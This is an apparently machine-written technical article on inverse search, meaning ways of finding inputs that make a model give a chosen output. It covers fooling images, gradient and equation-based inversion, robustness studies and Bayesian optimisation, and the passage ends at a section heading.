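# Generating test inputs for machine-learning models by searching backwards from a wanted output

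## The problem of finding an input for a wanted output

Inverse search is the search for an input that makes a machine-learning model produce a chosen output. Researchers also call it inverse mapping, network inversion or preimage search. A bank's engineers may want a loan application that their credit model scores at exactly 50 per cent. Someone testing an image classifier may want a picture that it labels as a stop sign, and someone testing a language model may want a prompt that leads to one particular sentence.

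A model can be treated as a function f that takes an input x (a row of numbers, a picture, a text) and returns an output f(x), such as a class, a probability for each class, or more text. Computing the output from an input takes one calculation, but finding an input that gives a wanted output is harder, because nothing in the model computes x from f(x) and the output usually holds much less information than the input. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits may reduce 784 pixels to ten probabilities.

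Testers want to search backwards from an output mainly because the outputs they care about are rare. If a model gives a certain bad answer to one input in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 random inputs will miss it nine times out of ten. As Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, when an output is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no instance of it, so the tester cannot tell whether its probability is one in ten billion or far lower. To learn the true frequency of some rare next words in three small language models, they had to run about 4.3 billion random inputs per model for each type of text. Rare outputs still matter when a model is widely used, because enough use can make a low-probability output certain to occur eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*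 (2026) points out.

A second reason applies even when outputs are not especially rare. A varied set of inputs may not produce a varied set of outputs. *Guided test case generation through AI enabled output space exploration* (2018) made this point about an industrial train control system. It looked for outputs that the existing tests had never produced, then worked backwards through a neural network to find inputs that would produce them. Rihani (2026), in *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, applies the argument to machine learning. A tester can cover every pair of input settings and still miss whole regions of behaviour, because some properties, such as fairness between groups or whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, belong to the predictions and not to any single combination of inputs.

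The *target* is the output the tester wants. It may be a class, a distribution over classes (70 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog), an exact text, or a described behaviour such as a rude reply. The *preimage* is the set of all inputs that produce the target, and it may be empty or contain one input or very many. Testers usually care only about inputs within some allowed region, so *PREMAP* (2024), a method for approximating preimages, defines a restricted preimage as the set of all x in the region C for which the model's output f(x) falls in the target set O. A *query* is one run of the model on a candidate input, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much work a search takes. A *black-box* search uses only the outputs of its queries. A *white-box* search also uses the model's weights or its gradients, which measure how the output changes with a small change in each part of the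 input.

### A model with two inputs

A model small enough to solve by hand already shows the main difficulties. Let it take two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and return

p = sigmoid(2a − b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can stand for a probability, such as the probability of approving a loan. Raising a raises p, and raising b lowers it.

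If the target output is 0.8, undoing the sigmoid gives z = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, so every solution satisfies 2a − b = 1.386. Within the allowed square, this equation describes a line segment from (a, b) = (0.693, 0) to (1, 0.614). Both (0.8, 0.214) and (0.9, 0.414) lie on it, so knowing that the output is 0.8 isn't enough to determine which input produced it. A target of 0.5 gives another segment, 2a = b. Its points are *boundary inputs*, inputs for which a classifier gives two classes nearly equal scores.

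The preimage of 0.9 is empty. Undoing the sigmoid gives 2.197, but 2a − b is at most 2, at a = 1, b = 0, where p is about 0.881. A search for an input that gives 0.9 will end up in that corner. Here algebra proves that no such input exists. With a large network, the tester knows only that the search failed, which could mean that no such input exists or that the search was too weak to find it.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) notes that many inputs generally match a target inside a network, and that the search's starting point and path determine which one it finds. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, write that a preimage, the set of all inputs that produce a given output, can consist of several separate regions and takes a lot of computation to recover. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*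 (2025) treats the exact set as intractable and instead computes one set that fits inside it and another that encloses it. Most testers look for only one or a few inputs from the preimage.

Some targets are also unreachable, though how common they are depends on the kind of target. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez looked for words that a model can never rank first, whatever its input, in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). The last layer of a language model holds one vector of weights per word. If one word's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors (the smallest convex shape containing them), some other word always scores higher, ignoring constant offsets. They found such words in 13 of 150 public models, all 13 of them translation models. The words were mostly rare fragments that hardly affect translation quality.

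Most sufficiently long texts, however, cannot be produced exactly by any prompt of a given length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* by counting prompts and texts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes with finite precision, so it can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length. There are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts, where m is the number of vectors in the prompt, d is the number of coordinates in each vector, r bounds the size of the vectors and ε is the smallest difference that affects the calculation. There are V^n possible texts of n tokens (words or pieces of words), where V is the size of the vocabulary. Once n passes a length proportional to m, there are more texts than distinguishable prompts, and the share of texts that some prompt can produce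 shrinks exponentially as n grows. The bound applies to a model that always picks the most likely next token.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers have some input for every output, for almost all settings of the weights. Two simpler components, attention on its own and a plain two-layer network, lack that guarantee. This result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues because Jiang and Haghtalab allow inputs of unlimited size and precision and consider outputs of the same dimension as the inputs, whereas Meyer and colleagues consider a short prompt of finite precision and a long output text. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that their theorem proves only that an input exists, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible.

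### Giving a search a direction

A search needs a way to compare two candidates that both miss the target. It uses an *objective function*, which gives each candidate a single number measuring how far its output is from the target. The search tries to minimize this number, or to maximize it if the function measures closeness instead. For the target 0.8, an obvious choice is |p − 0.8|. A cruder choice is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss.

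The choice of objective matters a lot when the target is rare, such as a p of at least 0.88 from the small model. Only inputs in a triangle at the corner a = 1, b = 0 reach this target. The triangle covers about one part in 70,000 of the square, so random drawing needs some 70,000 queries on average. A search can instead start at a = 0.5, b = 0.5, where p is 0.622, test a step of 0.1 up or down in each input, and move to the best neighbour. With the shortfall 0.88 − p as the objective, raising a to 0.6 cuts the shortfall from 0.258 to 0.212, so the search moves there and repeats the process. It reaches the corner in ten moves and fewer than 40 queries. With the hit-or-miss objective, the starting point and all four neighbours score 1. No move is better than any other, so the search stops where it began or wanders at random.

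Software testers knew about this problem long before they turned to neural networks. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, give the example of a program that does something special only if x equals 42. The distance |x − 42| can guide the search because it shrinks with every step in the right direction. A true-or-false check instead creates a *plateau*, where all nearby candidates score the same. Han, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, explain that simple hill climbing stops on a plateau because no neighbour improves the score. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) calls this the flag problem. For text, it replaces the check "does this string equal Hello?" with the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to get "Hello". The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit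 Test Generation* (2021) makes it a rule that an objective should vary more or less continuously rather than return a true-or-false value.

Testers of machine-learning models often have a graded signal, since many classifiers return probabilities. If the model returns only the winning label, the signal changes in steps. Rihani's objective falls in between. It adds up a 0 or a 1 for each of five properties of the output, with an extra penalty for infeasible inputs, so the score improves when a third property is right but not when the fourth is merely close. Even with a graded signal, the search can get stuck at an input that scores better than all its neighbours but doesn't produce the wanted output.

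### Four questions about a reported success

The *hit rate* is the share of attempts in which the model gave the target. For a numerical target, the hit rate means little unless the tolerance is also stated. In the small model, about 3.8 per cent of all inputs give a p within 0.01 of 0.8, but only about 0.4 per cent give one within 0.001.

An input is *valid* if people recognise it as belonging to the model's task. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An animal classifier will label a photograph of a car as some animal, but the tester learns little from this about how it handles animals. A method can have a perfect hit rate and still produce very few valid inputs. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*,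 produced images to which digit classifiers gave a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for every other. The images look like random noise for all but the simplest of the networks. They expose a weakness in the classifiers but don't show what errors the classifiers make on handwriting.

A search that alters a known example to make the model err needs *label preservation*, which means that a person would still put the altered input in its original class. If a picture of a 5 has turned into a picture of a 1 and the model answers "1", the model is right. Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge the output of five test generators. On photographs of house numbers, 90 per cent of the images from one tool, Sinvad, were valid, but only 9 per cent of those valid images had kept their label. For the other valid images, an answer that differed from the original label was no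 evidence that the model had made a mistake. Label preservation doesn't apply when a search builds an input from nothing, because there is no original label to keep.

A search should be compared with a *random baseline*, the result of drawing inputs at random with the same number of queries. In the small model, random drawing needs about 26 queries on average to get a p within 0.01 of 0.8, so a search that takes 100 is worse than chance, however high its hit rate. Sahin and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 7,029 branches (points where a program's path divides) in 23 web services, setting a guided search against a random walk that keeps altering a test without regard to its score. Both succeeded more than half the time on 1,429 branches, only the guided search did on 1,047, only the random walk did on 116, and neither did on 4,437. These are ordinary programs rather than learned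 models, but in either case, success on a target that random search also reaches easily doesn't show that the guidance helped.

A fair comparison between search and random testing also has to count queries. Rihani compares 189 tests found by search with 189 random ones, but the search used about 150 queries for each target, or about 28,000 in all. A stricter baseline would draw 28,000 random inputs and keep the best 189.

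### The families of method

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering and combining those that score best. Bayesian optimisation suits models that are slow or expensive to query, and uses the results so far to choose each new query. Equation solving treats "output equals target" as a set of equations in the unknown input and solves them numerically. Latent-space search explores an image generator's *latent space*, the space of short number vectors that the generator turns into pictures, so every candidate comes from a generator trained to draw plausible ones. Prompt search varies the text given to a language model until the wanted answer appears.

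Another approach is to train a second model to map scores back to inputs, as *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) describes. The tester uses the second model to generate a candidate input, then checks it on the first. Hess and Feuerriegel instead design the predictor itself so that, for any threshold, the inputs scoring at or below it form a finite collection of ellipsoids that one can write down exactly. This only helps someone who can still choose the model, which a tester usually can't.

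## Images evolved or solved for pixel by pixel

The most direct way to search for an image is to treat every pixel as an unknown and use the classifier's output to guide changes. A 28 × 28 greyscale digit has 784 unknowns, and a 256 × 256 colour picture has nearly 200,000. Researchers have tried evolutionary algorithms, which need only the class scores. They have also tried gradients and equation solvers, which use the weights as well. These searches often reach very high scores, but usually with pictures that nobody would recognise.

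### An evolutionary algorithm step by step

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a *population*, a set of candidate inputs that are usually random. It scores each candidate with the objective function. *Selection* keeps the best-scoring candidates as parents. *Crossover* makes a child that takes some of its values from one parent and the rest from another, and *mutation* changes a few of the child's values at random. The algorithm then scores the children and repeats the process until a candidate reaches the target or the algorithm has used all its allowed queries.

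Suppose the target for the earlier two-input model, p = sigmoid(2a − b), is at least 0.85, and the population is (0.9, 0.8), (0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), with p equal to 0.731, 0.622, 0.574 and 0.378. Selection keeps (0.9, 0.8), which has a high a, and (0.3, 0.1), which has a low b. A child with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 scores 0.846, more than either parent. The other child, (0.3, 0.8), scores only 0.450 and is discarded. If mutation then raises a from 0.9 to 0.95 in the better child, p becomes 0.858, which meets the target and ends the search.

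*Deep Learning for Explicitly Modeling Optimization Landscapes* (Baluja, 2017) explains why crossover can help. Crossover passes sets of values together from parent to child, so combinations that work tend to survive, while the search stops exploring values that occur only in poor candidates. The procedure needs no gradient, so it works on a black-box model.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures for two networks that were standard at the time. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. They evolved the pictures to maximise the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the chosen class. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly got *fooling images*, which a network assigns to a class with near certainty although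 people see no such object in them.

An ordinary evolutionary run works towards one class, so 1,000 classes would take 1,000 runs. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the best picture found so far for each class. At each step it picks a picture from the archive at random, mutates it and measures the model's confidence for every class. The mutated picture replaces the stored one for each class where it scores higher, so a mutated starfish picture may become the best baseball picture so far. They describe the algorithm as using mutation but not crossover.

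The study compared two *encodings*, or ways of storing a picture for mutation. The *direct encoding* stores every pixel separately, as one brightness value for a digit and three colour values for a photograph. It begins with random noise, and each number starts with a 10 per cent chance of mutating, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. The *indirect encoding* stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so a single mutation can change the whole picture. CPPNs are built from simple functions such as sines, which repeat a pattern, and Gaussian curves, which make it symmetrical. They can draw recognisable things. People on the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name its breeder had chosen.

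On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, pictures that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. These pictures looked like television static. The CPPN pictures reached the same confidence within a few generations and had more strokes, such as vertical bars for a 1.

The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations the median confidence over all classes was only 21.59 per cent, although pictures for 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs is 60.3 per cent overall and 86.7 per cent when it classifies them correctly, so a confidence threshold would not have filtered out the evolved pictures.

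Dogs and cats were an exception, with low scores throughout. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both related to ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. The network was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of other things, which could make it harder to fool. Alternatively, a picture that raises the score for a Japanese spaniel may also raise the scores for similar breeds, which keeps any one score low because the probabilities must add up to one.

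Nguyen and colleagues judged for themselves that people would not recognise the pictures, and they report no test with other viewers. They also acknowledge that many CPPN pictures contain something typical of their class, and that a viewer who knows the label can often see the connection. For example, the starfish picture has orange on blue, and the baseball has red stitching on white. A few pictures do resemble their class. In many pictures, removing extra copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the network's confidence, which suggested to them that the networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object.

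Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to tell classes apart, and in doing so divides up the whole space of possible images, including the vast part that contains no photographs. An image deep inside the lion region, far from the border with any other class, can get a higher lion score than a photograph of a real lion.

Some of the pictures also fooled other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64 per cent of the pictures evolved on either one. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on about a fifth. When the scores of three networks were averaged, evolution still found pictures with at least 90 per cent average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

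Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST they did this 14 times in succession, and new fooling images still reached a median confidence above 97 per cent on 12 of the retrained networks. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence for new CPPN pictures from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, so it had learned to detect the style of CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed anything recognisable.

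### Following the gradient

A tester who has the model's weights doesn't need to evolve a population of images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a blank image and use backpropagation to calculate how the class score changes with each pixel. They then change all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeat. Training a network uses the same calculation but changes the weights instead of the image. The idea dates from 1990, and Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, note that early attempts often produced noisy images.

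Simonyan and colleagues maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the score of the chosen class for image I, and λ sets the weight of a penalty on extreme pixel values. S is the raw score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. With two classes scoring 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.881. Raising its score to 4 increases the probability to 0.982, but so does lowering the other class's score to −2, which adds nothing of the wanted class to the image. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less clear.

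Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method with the probability as the objective and no penalty, and reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. A penalty on pixel values made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6 per cent for the classes shown in the paper. Stronger blurring at each step made some images clearer still, but images for many classes never reached 99 per cent confidence.

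### Solving for the pixels

Pattichis and colleagues choose a complete output distribution and solve for an image that produces it, whereas gradient ascent maximizes a single score. Their forward method treats the network as a set of equations and applies root finding. It starts from a random image and computes the *Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each output responds to each pixel. It uses this table to estimate what change to the image would produce the target output, makes that change, and computes a new Jacobian.

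In the small model, two steps are enough to get close to a target of 0.8. At a starting point of (0.5, 0.5), p is 0.622, and it rises by 0.470 per unit of a and falls by 0.235 per unit of b. At these rates, the shortest step that would add the missing 0.178 leads to (0.802, 0.349), but p is only 0.778 there because the sigmoid flattens along the way. A second step leads to (0.853, 0.324), where p is 0.799. A different starting point would lead to a different place on the line of solutions. Pattichis and colleagues use the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which takes smaller steps where such linear estimates are poor, and they allow it up to 30 iterations. It is certain to converge only if it starts close enough to a solution.

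Their backward method takes the network apart and inverts one layer at a time. It works only on networks made of linear layers (a matrix W times the input, plus a constant vector b) and activation functions that can be undone, with a softmax at the end. The steps are:

1. Undo the softmax by taking the logarithm of each wanted probability and subtracting the average of these logarithms.
2. Undo the activation function of the last layer, and return an error if the numbers grow without bound.
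3. Subtract b and multiply by the pseudoinverse of W, which gives the smallest input that produces the wanted values, if any input does.
4. Add a random vector from the null space of W.
5. Treat the result as the wanted output of the layer before, and continue back to the pixels.
6. Run the finished image through the network, and return an error if it doesn't give the wanted distribution.

The *null space* of a layer is the set of changes to its input that don't affect its output. Suppose a layer adds two numbers, so that W = [1 1], and the wanted value is 3. The pseudoinverse gives (1.5, 1.5). Adding t to one number and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the sum, so every (1.5 + t, 1.5 − t) is a solution. For example, t = 0.5 gives (2, 1), and t = 4 gives (5.5, −2.5). The algorithm picks its null-space vectors at random, so each run can return a different image.

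A one-layer digit classifier turns 784 pixels into ten scores, so its null space, the set of changes to an image that don't affect any score, has at least 774 dimensions. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, used null spaces to hide images. They made a picture that looks like one thing to people, but the network classifies it by a component people don't notice. Later layers never receive what the first layer discards. For networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero, the null space of the whole network is that of the first weight matrix, according to *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026).

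Pattichis and colleagues tried the backward method on networks with one, two and six linear layers, which classify 91.5, 95.4 and 96.9 per cent of MNIST validation digits correctly. They used the forward method on two vision transformers they had fine-tuned on MNIST, a tiny one with 95.7 per cent accuracy and DINOv3-Base with 99.8 per cent. Their threshold of 0.9 for the chosen digit's probability already keeps the probability of every other digit at or below 0.1, because the probabilities sum to one.

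Only the one-layer network's images look somewhat like digits, and DINOv3's noise looks the most random. Pattichis and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness grows with the complexity of the network, but the methods themselves may also produce the noise. The backward method adds a fresh random vector at every layer, so a deeper network gets more of them. The forward method starts from a random image, and noise that doesn't affect the output can remain. An earlier method by two of the same researchers started from training images and ended close to them. The noise is therefore little evidence of what a typical accepted image looks like.

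### Whether the backward method finds every input

Pattichis and colleagues write that the backward method generates all possible input images for a given output. This is nearly right for a single linear layer, where every solution is the pseudoinverse solution plus some null-space vector, but it is wrong for a whole network.

The method already loses solutions when it undoes the softmax. For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it computes the scores 1.099 and −1.099. Any other pair with the same difference, such as 2.099 and −0.099, gives the same probabilities, but the method never looks for inputs that produce those other scores.

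The activation function can also cause errors, because the fully connected networks use SELU, whose output never falls below about −1.76. If the two numbers in the W = [1 1] example come from a SELU layer, (1.5, 1.5) is possible but (5.5, −2.5) is not, so a random draw can produce an error even though solutions exist. If the wanted value is −4, there is no solution, since two numbers above −1.76 can't add up to −4. The error message is the same in both cases.

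The method is also less exact because it has to keep the arithmetic stable. Each weight matrix has *singular values*, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Inverting the matrix involves dividing by these values, and dividing by a very small one magnifies any error. The method therefore discards singular values that are much smaller than the largest, for example more than 100 times smaller. If a layer multiplies one number by 1 and another by 0.001, and the wanted outputs are 1 and 0.001, the only correct input is (1, 1), but the method returns (1, 0) because it has discarded the 0.001. The random step can't repair this, because the layer's null space contains only zero.

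Also, none of the published steps keeps pixel values within the range a real image can have. If the two numbers in the first example were pixels between 0 and 1, no image could give a sum of 3, but the method would still return (1.5, 1.5).

Because of the check at the end, any image the method returns does give the wanted output, but the method may fail to find such an image even when one exists. Pattichis and colleagues don't report how often either method succeeds over repeated runs or compare the results with random images, and they use only one dataset, MNIST.

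### Newer classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) report hit rates on ImageNet in *SPOOF*. They repeated both evolutionary searches from 2014 on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On AlexNet, their medians of 90.8 per cent for CPPN pictures and 25.9 per cent for direct ones are close to the original figures. They also tried a much simpler search of their own, SPOOF. Starting from a black image, it sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number and keeps the change if the confidence rises, repeating this 50,000 times.

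The table gives the median confidence, then the share of the 1,000 classes for which Gupta and colleagues count the search as successful, both in per cent. Queries are counted per class.

| Search | Queries | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding | 2,000 | 90.8 / 93.4 | 51.6 / 87.0 | 79.5 / 93.9 |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9 / 65.4 | 28.7 / 81.3 | 95.1 / 100 |
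| CPPN encoding | 50,000 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 81.8 / 97.1 | 92.4 / 99.7 |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9 / 99.1 | 79.5 / 96.4 | 99.5 / 100 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9 / 89.1 | 98.0 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 100 |

The direct encoding therefore did poorly on ImageNet in 2014 largely because it had too few queries. With about six times as many, it reaches near certainty on AlexNet. The transformer is the newest of the three networks and the easiest to fool with pixel noise. However, the table counts images as successes even at low confidence, so an 81.3 per cent success rate appears beside a median confidence of 28.7 per cent. The search can also work without a population. SPOOF doesn't use one, yet on ResNet-50 it reaches a higher median confidence than either evolutionary search with the same number of queries, and it changes only about 1 per cent of the image. Its mean confidence there is 79.5 per cent,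 well below its median, so it does badly on a minority of classes.

Gupta and colleagues retrained the classifiers with fooling images as an extra class, but this helped less than it had for Nguyen and colleagues in 2014. On AlexNet, the median for CPPN pictures fell only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent. This may be because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. The clearest gain was for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. SPOOF still reached 99.7 per cent on the same retrained network when given three times its original budget.

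Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained a generator network to produce such images instead of using an evolved population or a hill climb. They did this for four collections of small images, including MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifiers gave labels with near-total confidence to pictures quite unlike their training data. Suhail and Sethi show examples but give no success rate.

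### Robustly trained classifiers

*Adversarial training* is the standard defence against small misleading changes to an image. Developers train the network on images altered to cause errors, so that it learns to keep the right label. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial training may not also teach a network to reject noise images, because they are very different from any real photograph.

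Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that it helps, but not enough. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the chosen class a confidence above 0.9. They used many such images to estimate the number of directions in which accepted images vary, as measured by the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main axes. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly across them.

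A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The images that a standard classifier accepted as one class had a participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions along which they vary) of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust ones were at about 250. Each search starts from independent noise and stops as soon as its score passes 0.9, so part of the measured spread must come from the starting points. Still, a search from a random point finds an accepted image very close by in a standard network and much further away in a robust one.

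The images also become more recognisable as robust accuracy rises. None of the samples Salvatore and colleagues show at 43 per cent robust accuracy is recognisable. At 60 per cent they point to a recognisable dog and horse, and at 71 per cent to a horse, a dog and a deer. The remaining classes still gave noise.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from real photographs and searches for images that are at least a set distance from the original but keep the same label from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the search turned pictures into coloured noise, and the classifier still gave the right label with almost full confidence every time. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85 per cent on clean images to 8 per cent on the most altered ones, though the 8 per cent comes from only 12 judgements. An adversarially trained network with 45 per cent robust accuracy kept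 its label just as reliably.

Borji also tried to detect these images automatically. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence flagged none of them. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data flagged all of them. When he added that distance to the search's objective, the detector flagged none of the resulting images, and the search succeeded as often as before.

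In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) describe a 2020 experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who searched pixel by pixel for images that two digit or CIFAR-10 classifiers would label differently. Even when both classifiers were robust, the images could look like noise, and people often could not recognise them. Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching the latent space of an image generator.

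A pixel search can also produce recognisable pictures without a generator if it favours changes to large areas. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels gave noise. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all the layers at once. At each step they shifted the image slightly and added noise, so that the match couldn't depend on exact pixel values. For "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", this gave recognisable volcanoes without any training. Salvatore and colleagues had found only noise with the same type of CLIP model, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. CLIP gives high scores to both the noise and the recognisable pictures, but a search that changes each pixel independently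 is far more likely to end in noise.

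## Bayesian optimisation when each query is costly

The evolutionary searches for ImageNet pictures used up to 50,000 queries per class. That is practical when the model runs quickly on the tester's own computer, but not when each query costs money, takes minutes or counts against a limit. *Bayesian optimisation* is designed to use far fewer queries by doing much more calculation between them. It fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model of the objective function to the results so far, and uses that model to choose the next input to query.

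### Predictions, uncertainty and the next query

The statistical model is usually a *Gaussian process*. For every untried input it gives a predicted objective value and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar values, and a function called the *kernel* specifies how similar. A common kernel for two inputs x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / ℓᵢ)²),

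where the *length scale* ℓᵢ sets how far the i-th number in the input can change before the objective values become unrelated. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The prediction is easy to calculate from a single result. Suppose the objective is a loss, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first query returned −1. At an untried input whose kernel value with the first is k, the prediction is −k and its standard deviation is √(1 − k²). If the input is a single number and the length scale is 0.2, a point 0.1 away has k = 0.88, so the prediction is −0.88 with a deviation of 0.47. A point 0.4 away has k = 0.14, which gives −0.14 with a deviation of 0.99, almost the same as before any query. With more results, the calculation requires inverting a table of kernel values for all pairs of queried inputs. The time this takes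 grows with the cube of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries take about a thousand times as long.

An *acquisition function* combines the prediction and the deviation into one score for each candidate. The best-known one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero whenever it fails to. For a loss to be minimised, with a best value of m, a prediction of μ and a deviation of σ, it is

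EI = (m − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (m − μ) / σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

Suppose the lowest loss so far is 0.30. A candidate with a predicted loss of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has z = −0.5, so its expected improvement is −0.05 × 0.309 + 0.10 × 0.352, or about 0.020. A candidate with a predicted loss of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has z = 2, so its expected improvement is 0.02 × 0.977 + 0.01 × 0.054, also about 0.020. Exploring an uncertain region therefore has about the same expected improvement here as refining a good result, although the first candidate will probably have a loss above 0.30.

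Other acquisition functions break this tie. The *probability of improvement*, Φ(z), is 31 per cent for the uncertain candidate and 98 per cent for the safe one, so it favours refining. A *confidence bound* is the prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 2, the bound is 0.15 for the uncertain candidate and 0.26 for the safe one, so choosing the lower bound favours exploring.

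The whole search runs as follows:

1. Query a few inputs at random and record their objective values.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, including its length scales, to all the results so far.
3. Find the untried input with the highest acquisition score (or the lowest bound).
4. Query the model on that input and add the result to the record.
5. Return to step 2, until a query produces the target or the budget runs out.

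### The Parzen estimator in Optuna

Optuna, an open-source library for tuning machine-learning models, offers another statistical model, the *tree-structured Parzen estimator*. A Gaussian process estimates the objective value of a given input. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the Parzen estimator instead starts from the objective values and estimates which inputs tend to go with good values.

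Watanabe (2023) describes the algorithm in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*. It sorts the past queries by result and puts the best ones (the top tenth in Optuna, at most 25) in one group and the rest in another. It places a small bell curve on each past input and averages the curves within each group, which gives a density l(x) for the better group and g(x) for the rest. It then draws candidates from l(x) and queries the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). By default, Optuna starts with 10 random queries and then compares 24 candidates at each step.

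For example, after 40 queries the better group holds 4 inputs and the other group holds 36. A candidate with l = 3 and g = 0.5 has a ratio l/g of 6. A candidate with l = 4 and g = 2 has a ratio of only 2, because many poor results also came from that region.

"Tree-structured" means the method can handle an input field that exists only when another field has a certain value, such as a second applicant's income on a loan form. Watanabe points out that ranking candidates by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of improvement, so the search tends to stay close to good results it has already found.

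Inverse search can also suffer when the algorithm fits a separate density for each part of the input, as in Optuna's description of its procedure. In the earlier two-input model, every input with b = 2a gives exactly 0.5, including (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Because a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 have each worked well in different inputs, separate densities can lead the algorithm to suggest (0.2, 0.8), where p is only 0.40. Optuna has an option to fit the parts jointly. Watanabe tried 1,024 combinations of settings on 51 optimisation problems, with 200 queries per run, and recommends joint densities, which did worse mainly on one test function with many separate low points.

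### Software test data of an exact length

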